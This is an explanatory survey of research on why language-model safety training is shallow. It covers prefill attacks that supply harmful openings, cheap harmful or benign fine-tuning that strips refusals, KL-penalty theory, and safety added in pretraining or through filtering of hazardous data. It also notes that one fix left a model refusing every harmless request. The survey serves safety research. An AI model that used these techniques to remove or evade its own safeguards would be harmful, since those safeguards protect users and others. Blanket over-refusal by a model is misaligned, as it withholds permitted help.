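# Safety instilled during pretraining as a test of why safety training is shallow

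## How language models are made safe and how that safety is undone

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Safety training teaches it to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for breaking into a house. Developers usually do this training last, after the model has learned language and most of its knowledge from a very large body of text. The safety training holds up in ordinary use, but a little further training can undo it, sometimes even when the new material is harmless. Researchers disagree about why. The safety training may come too late, be too small, keep the model too close to its original state, leave the harmful ability intact, or use too narrow a range of examples. Putting safety material into the first stage of training changes only some of these conditions, so it can test the explanations as well as being a possible remedy.

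### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all of the data. The model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous corpus. In doing so it learns grammar, facts and programming, as well as what harmful text looks like, since the corpus contains some. Midtraining, also called annealing, is a shorter run of the same next-token prediction on selected text. These two stages produce the base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may write more questions.

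Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce good answers to a set of requests. In preference optimisation, they supply two answers to the same request and train the model to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a scoring program or a second model rewards the good ones.

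Few developers publish figures for all of this, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole development of a family of open models. The table follows one of these models, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and answers directly instead of writing out its reasoning first.

| Stage | Material | Amount | Safety share of post-training prompts |
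|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Crawled text, scientific papers | 5.9 trillion tokens | – |
| Midtraining | Selected web text, mathematics, code, some instruction data | 100 billion tokens | – |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with shorter ones | 50 billion tokens | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with written-out reasoning | Requests and answers | 45.4 billion tokens | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, direct answers | Requests and answers | 3.4 billion tokens | 5% |
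| Preference optimisation | Pairs of answers | 260,000 pairs | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning | Instructions, mathematics, code, chat | 172,000 prompts | No safety category |

If the safety examples were of average length, the two supervised stages would together contain about 2 billion tokens of safety text, or roughly 0.03% of the total of 6.1 trillion tokens. The true figure is probably lower, because refusals tend to be shorter than worked solutions in mathematics. But the estimate counts only deliberate safety training in post-training. It leaves out the warnings and moral arguments in ordinary web text, and any instruction data in midtraining that concerns safety.

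*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, another open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in midtraining (including long-context training) and 37.5 billion in post-training. Midtraining is far larger than in Olmo 3, but post-training still accounts for only about a third of one per cent of all training tokens.

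Olmo 3's direct-answer model already had most of its measured safety after supervised fine-tuning. Its average score on safety benchmarks, where higher is safer, was 89.5 at that point, 89.9 after preference optimisation and 87.6 after reinforcement learning. Preference optimisation includes a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Many reinforcement learning recipes also include such a penalty, but Ettinger and colleagues dropped it from theirs to allow larger changes.

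### The first few tokens

Researchers usually measure safety by giving a model a fixed list of harmful requests and counting how many it fulfils. The share is the attack success rate, or ASR, and lower is safer. For a set *H* of requests and a model π,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Judge}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)) = \text{unsafe}\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if a judge, normally another language model, finds the answer unsafe, and 0 if not. Some authors keep the term for models under attack and write "harmfulness rate" for the same fraction when nobody is attacking.

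In supervised safety training, developers pair a harmful request with a refusal and raise the probability of every token in that refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that the resulting change was concentrated at the start of the answer. The paper tested two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

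They then took the base models, which had received no safety training, and supplied the opening words of a refusal. Without these words, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The figure fell to 16.4% with "I cannot" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the same openings reduced it from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0%. The training corpus contains many refusals, so a base model can continue one and lacks only the tendency to start one.

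This experiment establishes that a shortcut exists, which is not yet evidence that ordinary safety training takes it. For that, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its own base model along a set of harmful answers. At each position *k* in an answer *y* to a request *x* they computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

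which is the distance between the two models' predictions for the next token, given everything before it. The distance was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Deep into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted nearly the same words as the model without safety training. When the experimenters supplied more and more of a harmful opening, ASR climbed from near zero to over 50%.

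Safety training gives a model little practice at stopping a harmful reply it has already begun. People who write example answers do not write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful reply. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses immediately almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

In this first sense of "shallow" alignment, safety training has changed the model's behaviour mainly in the opening tokens of an answer. The evidence comes from 7-billion-parameter models that are now old, and Qi and colleagues do not claim that this shallowness explains every weakness. When they trained on examples that start harmfully and then turn back to a refusal, the trained model differed from its base further into the answer. They did this in post-training, so safety training does not have to be shallow in this sense just because it comes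 after pretraining.

### Undoing safety by fine-tuning

The second sense of "shallow" is that further training easily removes the safety behaviour. Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune finished models to adapt them to a task. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten other examples, which were not overtly harmful but taught the model to put obedience first, had much the same effect. Ordinary instruction datasets also weakened safety, though less. The researchers suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against it.

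Those models are now outdated, but later work on token depth tracked how the effect develops during fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, and ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens, which links the two senses of "shallow", at least for harmful data.

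The end point also lies above the base model's 68.6%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a recovered share of about 1.3, where 1 would mean that fine-tuning had returned the model exactly to its starting behaviour. Harmful fine-tuning evidently removes safety training and also teaches compliance, which a base model is not especially good at.

Benign fine-tuning, meaning further training on harmless data with no intent to remove safety, is more puzzling. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, going through the examples five times and updating every weight. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety reduced the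 damage but did not prevent it. With one selection method, the Llama model's ASR still reached 52.7%.

They also gave the models extra safety training first, on either 256 refusals or about 10,000, which brought the attack success rate to zero in both models. After fine-tuning on the same 100 harmless examples, Llama's rate rose to 85.7% with the smaller safety set and 59.6% with the larger one, and Qwen's rose to 72.4% and 67.5%. About forty times as much safety data therefore lowered the rate by 26 percentage points in Llama and 5 in Qwen. This is useful evidence on whether the amount of safety training matters, but it covers only amounts within post-training, where even 10,000 examples are few.

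In practice, many people fine-tune with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With LoRA, 100 harmless examples left the Llama model at 2.4%, lower than where it began. With 5,000 examples it reached 44.8%, while Qwen reached only 9.1%. Full-parameter training also did general damage. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 68.6% to 55.0%, so some of its lost safety may be part of a wider breakdown. Qwen gives clearer evidence that safety in particular was lost, since its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% while its safety collapsed.

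Restoring the safety behaviour was as easy as removing it. Ten safety examples returned ASR to zero after the 100-example run, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example run. Even without retraining, supplying an apologetic opening cut ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model that had received the larger safety set. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests and that fine-tuning disrupts only the last step, from recognition to refusal. The quick recovery is consistent with this. As a causal test, they copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because the final layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next token, so copying it comes close to copying the answer.

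### Three kinds of test

A safeguard can face three kinds of challenge. A prompt attack leaves the weights unchanged and works only through the text the model receives, which may include the opening words of its answer, supplied by the attacker. Benign fine-tuning changes the weights for a harmless purpose but can weaken the safeguard by accident. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model on harmful data in order to remove a safeguard or restore a capability. "Tamper resistance" is the amount of modification to the model's weights or internal activations that a safeguard can withstand.

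Passing one safety test is poor evidence that a model will pass another. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the models with extra safety training complied with none of the plain harmful requests at first, but with most of them after brief fine-tuning on harmless data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Offset Learning* that the choice of harmless data also matters a great deal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA and had a judge rate its answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The average rating was 1.01 before fine-tuning, 1.13 after fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca examples, and 4.64 after fine-tuning on openly harmful ones. It reached 2.82 when the examples were harmless requests reworded so that the model tended to refuse them, each paired with its normal helpful answer. The model had learned to stop refusing these requests,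 and this carried over to harmful ones.

The finding on ordinary data agrees with the small LoRA runs of Guo and colleagues and qualifies the claim that any harmless fine-tuning destroys safety. The effect on safety depends on both what the model learns from the data and how far its weights move.

The same experiments show two weaknesses of ASR. Wang and colleagues search answers for stock refusal phrases and count every answer without one as a success for the attacker. By that count, the reworded examples produced an ASR of 94%, but the average harm score was only 2.82, so many of the answers counted as successes were not very harmful. ASR figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies judged answers in similar ways.

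A low attack success rate (ASR) can also mislead. When the experimenters trained the model to give one fixed refusal to the reworded requests, ASR fell to zero, but the model then refused all 200 harmless requests in a separate test. The ten-example recovery that Guo and colleagues report may have the same problem. They checked scores on knowledge tests afterwards, but a model can keep those scores while refusing far too many requests in conversation.

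In all of these experiments, the safeguard came from post-training, and the experimenters varied the amount of safety data only within that stage. If the stage or the amount of safety training causes the fragility, safety learned in pretraining might last longer.

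## What each explanation predicts if safety is moved into pretraining

Any claim that safety lasts longer needs a measure of durability. The simplest is ASR after identical fine-tuning, and another is the recovered share. A further measure, the training needed to break the safeguard, fixes a level of harm in advance and counts the weight updates, examples or tokens it takes to get there. If $A_t$ is the ASR after *t* updates and τ is the chosen level of harm, the measures are

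$$A_t, \qquad R_t = \frac{A_t}{A_{\text{base}}}, \qquad T_\tau = \min\{t : A_t \ge \tau\}$$

These measures can rank the same models differently. Suppose an ordinary base model complies with 70% of harmful requests, and with 35% after safety training and later fine-tuning. Its recovered share is 0.5. Another model, which saw safety text in pretraining, complies with 20% both as a base model and after safety training and fine-tuning. Its recovered share is 1.0, yet it is the safer model because its compliance was much lower to begin with.

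Calculating the recovered share also requires using the same test before and after. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests base models on how they complete harmful text and instruction-tuned models on how they answer four standard sets of harmful requests, so dividing one result by the other would mean little.

The amount of training needed to break a safeguard is the closest of these measures to the effort an attacker needs. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on harmful data, the attack success rate passed 50% at the third or fourth update. But they used one learning rate and batches of 64 examples, and other settings would give a different count. To compare models fairly, experimenters need to use the strongest attack they can find against each one.

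### Lateness

On this explanation, safety training is fragile because it comes last. A model builds later learning on earlier learning, so a lesson absorbed early should be hard to remove without disturbing much else. Sam and colleagues write that safety introduced too late may be superficial and easy to remove, while safety introduced too early may damage capabilities or constrain the model before it has learned basic language. They suggest that the best time could lie in between, because very early safety text might compete with the learning of basic concepts and leave only crude rules, whereas a model with stable concepts could attach safety to them.

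The prediction is that the same safety data, in the same amount, should last longer when it comes earlier. Ordinary forgetting predicts the reverse. A neural network tends to lose what it has learned if it then trains for a long time on other things, unless it keeps practising the original material. Safety text confined to the first tenth of pretraining should therefore have little effect by the end, after trillions of tokens about everything else. If a hundred harmless examples can weaken safety training that came last, it is not obvious why safety training that came first should survive the rest of the corpus.

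In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) add documents about AI behaviour to the pretraining corpus. They argue that tendencies acquired early may be difficult to overwrite because pretraining accounts for most of the data and computation. This argument is mainly about volume and only incidentally about lateness. In their base models, documents inserted near the end of training changed behaviour more than documents spread throughout it, with about a tenth of the tokens. This result fits forgetting better than lateness, although it concerns how far behaviour moves rather than whether the change lasts under later training.

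Most safety pretraining avoids the conflict between lateness and forgetting, because the model keeps rehearsing the safety text until the end of the run. Sam and colleagues start the safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, but in each case it continues to the end. Their design therefore compares safety text given both early and late with safety text given only late. It has no model that receives safety text early and then stops receiving it, which is the case where lateness and forgetting disagree most sharply.

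Some evidence already counts against a strict version of the lateness explanation. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on a corpus that included safety text, to teach SmolLM2-1.7B, a standard model of the same size. The method is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's predictions on them. After further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student kept its safety better than a copy of the same model given ordinary safety post-training. The student's own pretraining was ordinary, so at least some of the gain in durability can be added after pretraining. Producing the teacher may still have required safety text in pretraining.

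### Small volume

The second explanation is that there is too little safety training to matter. Its best-known form is elasticity, the claimed tendency of a model to return, under further training, to the distribution on which it saw the most data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives elasticity from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because likely tokens need only short codes, and minimising prediction loss is equivalent to minimising the length of the compressed text. The paper can therefore treat training on several datasets as compressing them together.

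Take a large dataset $\mathcal{D}_1$ for pretraining, a smaller one $\mathcal{D}_2$ for alignment, and a very small one $\mathcal{D}_3$ for later fine-tuning, with $\mathcal{D}$ as their union. The compression rate $\gamma^{\mathcal{D}_i}$ is the compressed length of dataset *i* divided by its original length. To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues define a normalised rate, $\gamma^{\mathcal{D}_i/\mathcal{D}} = \log M - \gamma^{\mathcal{D}_i}$, where *M* is the number of distinct endpoints in a tree of the dataset's possible answers, cut off at the depth the model can represent. Writing $k = |\mathcal{D}_1|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$ and $l = |\mathcal{D}_3|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$, they state that for very large *k* and very small *l*

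$$\frac{d\gamma^{\mathcal{D}_2/\mathcal{D}}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma^{\mathcal{D}_1/\mathcal{D}}}{dl}\right), \qquad \frac{d\gamma^{\mathcal{D}_1/\mathcal{D}}}{dl} > 0, \quad \frac{d\gamma^{\mathcal{D}_2/\mathcal{D}}}{dl} > 0$$

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the amount of fine-tuning data grows, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about *k* times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

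The earlier estimate for Olmo 3, about 2 billion safety tokens in 6.1 trillion, gives a *k* of roughly 3,000. If its developers had made safety text 1% of all training tokens, *k* would have been about 100. On this account, durability should rise with the ratio of safety tokens to other tokens.

In the theorem, the model learns from the union of the datasets, so a safety token counts the same whenever it appears in training. The volume explanation therefore predicts that moving a fixed set of safety data from post-training into pretraining should change nothing, whereas the lateness explanation predicts that it should make a difference.

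There are three reasons to be cautious about the theorem. First, the proof assumes that the probabilities in all three datasets follow Pareto distributions (heavy-tailed curves) with identical parameters, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. Second, by the printed definition, a higher normalised rate means better compression, but the paper interprets a higher rate as worse. The mathematics therefore supports the relative size of the two changes more than their direction, and the claim that fine-tuning damages alignment has to rest on experiments. Third, the theorem accounts for the size of the fine-tuning data but not its content, which experiments by Wang and colleagues show matters a great deal.

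Ji and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. To test what they call resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama models on instruction, truthfulness and safety data, saving three checkpoints during training. They then trained earlier checkpoints on text generated by later ones, and later checkpoints on text generated by earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier text produced the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. On safety data the gaps were often small, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 in one case for Llama2-13B. The lower loss could also mean that earlier checkpoints generate more predictable text, which would be easier for any model to learn.

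Ji and colleagues' experiments on what they call rebound bear more directly on the fragility of safety training. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models approaching their pretraining distribution.

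They repeated this with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and with checkpoints of the small model TinyLlama taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Larger models and models with more pretraining fell faster at first and then more slowly, as elasticity predicts. But larger and better-trained models usually learn faster from any data, including the negative examples, and the experiment does not separate faster learning from a pull back towards what the model learned earlier. The same pattern appeared when they reversed the order on film reviews, training on negative examples first, so it is not specific to safety.

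Rebound also appears to conflict with the volume explanation. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) restates rebound as the claim that a more deeply aligned model has moved further from its stable pretrained state and so returns to it faster. Yet the theorem implies that more alignment data lowers *k*, which should slow the return. The two could both hold if 10,000 examples are enough to move the model but far too few to change *k* noticeably. In that case, extra safety data would speed up the return at the scale of post-training and slow it at the scale of pretraining. Nobody has tested this prediction across the whole range. Guo and colleagues found that a larger safety set left both of their models somewhat safer after harmless fine-tuning, but unlike Ji's team, they did not use negative examples.

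A pull towards pretraining is only part of the explanation. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on positive film reviews and then reversed the training until their behaviour scores returned to the starting level. If the models had returned to their old distribution, they should have assigned the reviews the same probability as before. Instead, the average log-probability per token was higher after reversal, at −2.893 for a model given 128 steps of positive training and −2.874 for one given 1,024, compared with −3.000 for the base model. The models also relearned the behaviour faster after longer initial training. A recovered share of 1 therefore shows that the behaviour has returned to its starting level, but some of the learning may remain in the weights.

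### The KL penalty

Another explanation blames the KL penalty that many reinforcement learning recipes include. For a request *x*, an answer *y*, a reward *r* and a penalty strength β, the policy π (the model under training) maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the best possible policy in a few lines. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. Dividing everything by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

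$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, next to the reference. Let $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and let $\pi^*$ be the resulting distribution. The expression becomes

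$$\min_\pi\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference multiplied by the exponential of the reward.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as updating a belief. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β sets how strongly the evidence counts. The paper also shows why developers want the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, and the model's text loses its fluency and variety.

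A case with only two possible answers shows what the formula means for safety. Let a refusal earn a reward of 1 and a harmful answer a reward of 0. In an ordinary reference model the harmful answer has a probability of 70%, and in a safer one 10%. After ideal training, the harmful answer keeps the following probability:

| Penalty strength β | Ordinary reference (70%) | Safer reference (10%) |
|---|---|---|
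| 1 | 46% | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.07% |

Training divides the odds of the harmful answer by the same factor whatever the reference, so a safer reference keeps its advantage after training. The odds are 21 times lower with the safer reference in every row. But weakening the penalty by reducing β from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the odds about as much as switching to the safer reference. If the penalty makes safety shallow, a developer could weaken it instead of changing pretraining.

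*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, notes that the reference model is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, so safer pretraining would have to act through that stage. It also notes that an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. But language models give every token some probability, so in practice a harmful answer becomes rare, not impossible.

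If this explanation is right, a safer base model should help by moving the reference, and removing the penalty should make safety more durable even if nothing else changes. But the derivation only gives the probability of a harmful answer at the end of safety training. It doesn't give the speed at which later fine-tuning raises that probability, which depends on the new data and the weights.

Supervised fine-tuning can help test whether a KL penalty makes safety training shallow. Sam and colleagues use it to teach their models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, with a general chat dataset and two safety datasets. Korbak and colleagues describe supervised training as minimising the divergence from the training examples to the model, an objective that does not include the base model. If a baseline trained only in this way still loses its safety under harmless fine-tuning, a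 KL penalty cannot be the cause in that case. If safety in pretraining makes such a model's safety more durable, the gain cannot come from escaping the penalty.

That would rule out the penalty as a necessary cause, but closeness to the base model could still matter, because a short fine-tuning run may not move the model far from where it started. *Can Native Safety Travel?* says that post-training in general often changes the weights only modestly, because its datasets are small and its optimisation is limited. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a set distance. Stopping early can therefore keep the model close to the base model without an explicit penalty.

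The structure of the training loss may have a similar effect. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, argue that the training signal is strong for the first tokens of an answer and weak for later ones in supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, showing that over a fixed number of training steps, predictions late in the answer stay close to the base model's. The proof relies on "autoregressive consistency", roughly a model's tendency to continue an answer as it began.

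Bach and colleagues also reduced this closeness to the base model. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they lowered the score of each token that the base model preferred more strongly than the safety-trained model did. The success rate of attacks that supply the first four tokens of a harmful answer fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. So resemblance to the base model makes a model more vulnerable to prompt attacks, whatever caused the resemblance. The experiment changed how the model chose tokens and did not test whether the safeguard would survive more training.

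### Capability left in place

Safety training may also leave the harmful ability intact and only add a small, localised change on top of it, which Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) call a "wrapper" in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They count an ability as present if a simple linear readout from some layer of the network gives the right result, even when the model's final output no longer does.

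In one experiment, they pretrained a small model to count how often certain letters occurred in a string, including *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings in which *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*. The model could succeed by counting *a* as before and adding one, and it largely learned to do this when it had rarely practised counting *b* in pretraining. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the original counting of *a*. Reverse fine-tuning, meaning further training on the original task, also restored it, in about 3,000 steps. A comparison model pretrained only to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count *a*.

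When *b* made up a larger share of the counting tasks in pretraining, the fine-tuned model used its ability to count *b*, even when the convenient pattern was absent. By analogy, safety text in pretraining might help less by being safe than by giving later safety training a better starting point than a stock refusal.

Jain and colleagues next pretrained models on short children's stories, some of which had plot twists. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, using three methods and two learning rates, and then retrained them to write twists again. A control model had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the models pretrained on twists included one in 44% to 88% of their stories, depending on the model, compared with 31% for the control. After 3,000 steps, the control had reached 81%, and the others ranged from 75% to 94%.

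The control is the most relevant result for pretraining. The control model had never learned to write twists, which slowed it down, but it eventually caught up. The individual figures are rough, but their general order is clear enough. Nearly all of them are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, and the classifier found twists in 12% of the control's stories before that model had been taught any.

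Read strictly, this explanation predicts that safety will last only if the model never learns the harmful capability, and that adding safety text while leaving the harmful text in place should make no difference to durability. Results from filtering hazardous subjects out of the corpus bear on the first prediction. The second is easier to refute, since any lasting benefit from added safety text would disprove it.

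How well the explanation applies depends on what the safeguard protects. A model can lack the precise steps for making a dangerous substance, but it is much harder to see how it could lack the ability to comply with a harmful request, since it routinely complies with other requests. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning redistributes the use of existing abilities and adds few new ones, so safety training makes refusal more likely but leaves harmful abilities available to the right trigger. The ten-example recovery reported by Guo and colleagues suggests that the ability to refuse persists in the same way.

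### Narrow examples

The last explanation is that safety training is shallow because of the examples it uses. *Generalization Limits* also argues that safety training is unlikely to carry over to attacks unlike those in its examples. If nearly every example pairs an obviously harmful request with an immediate refusal, the model learns mainly how to begin its response to obviously harmful requests. This would explain why the effects of safety training are concentrated in the first few tokens. If so, richer data should help even when it is added after pretraining.

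Qi and colleagues tested something close to this with their examples that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. Bach and colleagues later compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with and without this addition. Attacks that supply a harmful opening succeeded 23.0% of the time without it and 0.8% with it. For attacks that search automatically for a disruptive string of text to add to the request, the figures were 51.0% and 1.6%. After harmless fine-tuning with LoRA on Dolly, a public set of everyday instructions, the failure rate was 21.4% and 4.4%. (The paper labels this last measure a "rejection rate", although lower values evidently count as better.)

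These gains came from late training, which is evidence against the explanation that safety training is shallow because it comes late. But the fine-tuning on harmless data was mild, a single pass with LoRA, and full-parameter training would be a harder test.

The narrowness explanation would fail if broad safety data, with explanations, borderline cases and recoveries, produced safety no more durable than the same number of tokens of plain refusals did. It would also be less plausible if moving plain refusals into pretraining was alone enough to make them durable.

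| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lateness | The same data lasts longer when placed earlier | Late placement does as well, or an early block fades |
| Small volume | Durability rises with the share of safety tokens, at any stage | Placement matters with the amount held equal |
| KL penalty | Removing the penalty helps, and so does a safer reference | Safety trained without a penalty is equally fragile |
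| Capability left in place | Only never learning the capability lasts | Added safety text lasts although harmful text remains |
| Narrow examples | Richer data lasts longer, even late | Plain refusals last as long as rich data of equal size |

The explanations can be true together. A safeguard could be fragile both because its examples are narrow and because there are few of them, and a safer reference could matter only in recipes that use a penalty.

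### What changes when safety moves earlier

A model with safety in its pretraining usually differs from an ordinary one in several ways at once:

- The stage differs, and with it the amount of other training that follows.
- So does the number of safety tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens when they covered the whole of pretraining and midtraining, and about 500 million when they used midtraining alone.
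- The content is broader. Sam and colleagues include rewritten passages that explain why something is dangerous, alongside refusals.
- Documents replace conversations. In pretraining a model learns to predict every token, while supervised fine-tuning usually trains it only on the answer.
- Harmful text may disappear as safety text arrives. In the delayed conditions of Sam and colleagues, the model first reads only text rated safe, so a later start also means a longer period without harmful subjects.

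Moving safety training into pretraining also changes the size of each update. Jain and colleagues note that fine-tuning commonly uses a learning rate ten to a thousand times lower than the pretraining average. The same text can therefore change the model more in pretraining, largely because the updates are larger rather than because it comes earlier.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier start exposes the model to more safety data, but argue that timing must matter beyond quantity because their main effects do not rise steadily with the number of safety tokens. This counts against the simplest explanation based on quantity, in which more safety data always produces a larger effect, but it does not isolate timing, because changing the start also changes the length of the safe-only period.

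A matched experiment would train every model on the same safety documents, in the same format and the same number of times, but at different stages. One model would see them only in a block early in pretraining, another evenly throughout pretraining, a third in midtraining and a fourth after pretraining. Neutral text would replace the safety documents at the other stages, so that every model read the same total amount. All four models would then go through identical post-training and identical fine-tuning, both harmless and harmful. The experiment would also need to record or match the learning rate at the point where each model saw the safety documents.

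If safety training is shallow because it comes late, the early block of safety data should hold up better than the late one. If forgetting dominates, the early block should do worst. The volume explanation predicts no difference until the experimenters repeat the whole set of runs with ten times as many safety tokens. Replacing the rich documents with plain refusals would test the narrowness explanation, and filtering the corpus would test whether the capability has to be absent. Post-training with and without a KL penalty would measure the penalty's effect.

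The obstacle is compute. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, and they did not have enough compute to repeat runs with different random seeds. Testing four placements and two amounts with three seeds each would take 24 runs and about 480,000 hours, though the late conditions could branch from a shared checkpoint, which would save much of that time. Smaller models would need less compute, but the results might not hold for large ones.

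*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) comes closest to this design. In one comparison, three models train on the same safety reasoning data, and only the training stage differs.

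## Removing hazardous knowledge from the pretraining data

Data filtering removes documents on chosen subjects from the corpus before training. It most directly tests the explanation that safety training is shallow because it leaves the harmful capability in place, since a model never trained on a subject has no hidden knowledge of it to uncover. If a filtered model gained the knowledge as quickly as a model that had learned it and then been trained to suppress it, that would cast doubt on the explanation.

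### Filtering biology out of a corpus

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the main experiment of this kind, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens of selected text in midtraining. The models had the same architecture and differed only in how their training data was filtered.

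The researchers wanted to remove biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Testing for that knowledge directly would be dangerous, so they measured it with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its four-way multiple-choice questions cover subjects such as virology, and the answers are related to hazardous work but fairly harmless in themselves.

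The filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted candidate terms from about 15,000 research papers on the target subjects, and the researchers kept those that were much more typical of these papers than of general biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the corpus. The strong filter discarded every document with two or more, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it passed documents with two or more terms to a small classifier, which removed 4.96%.

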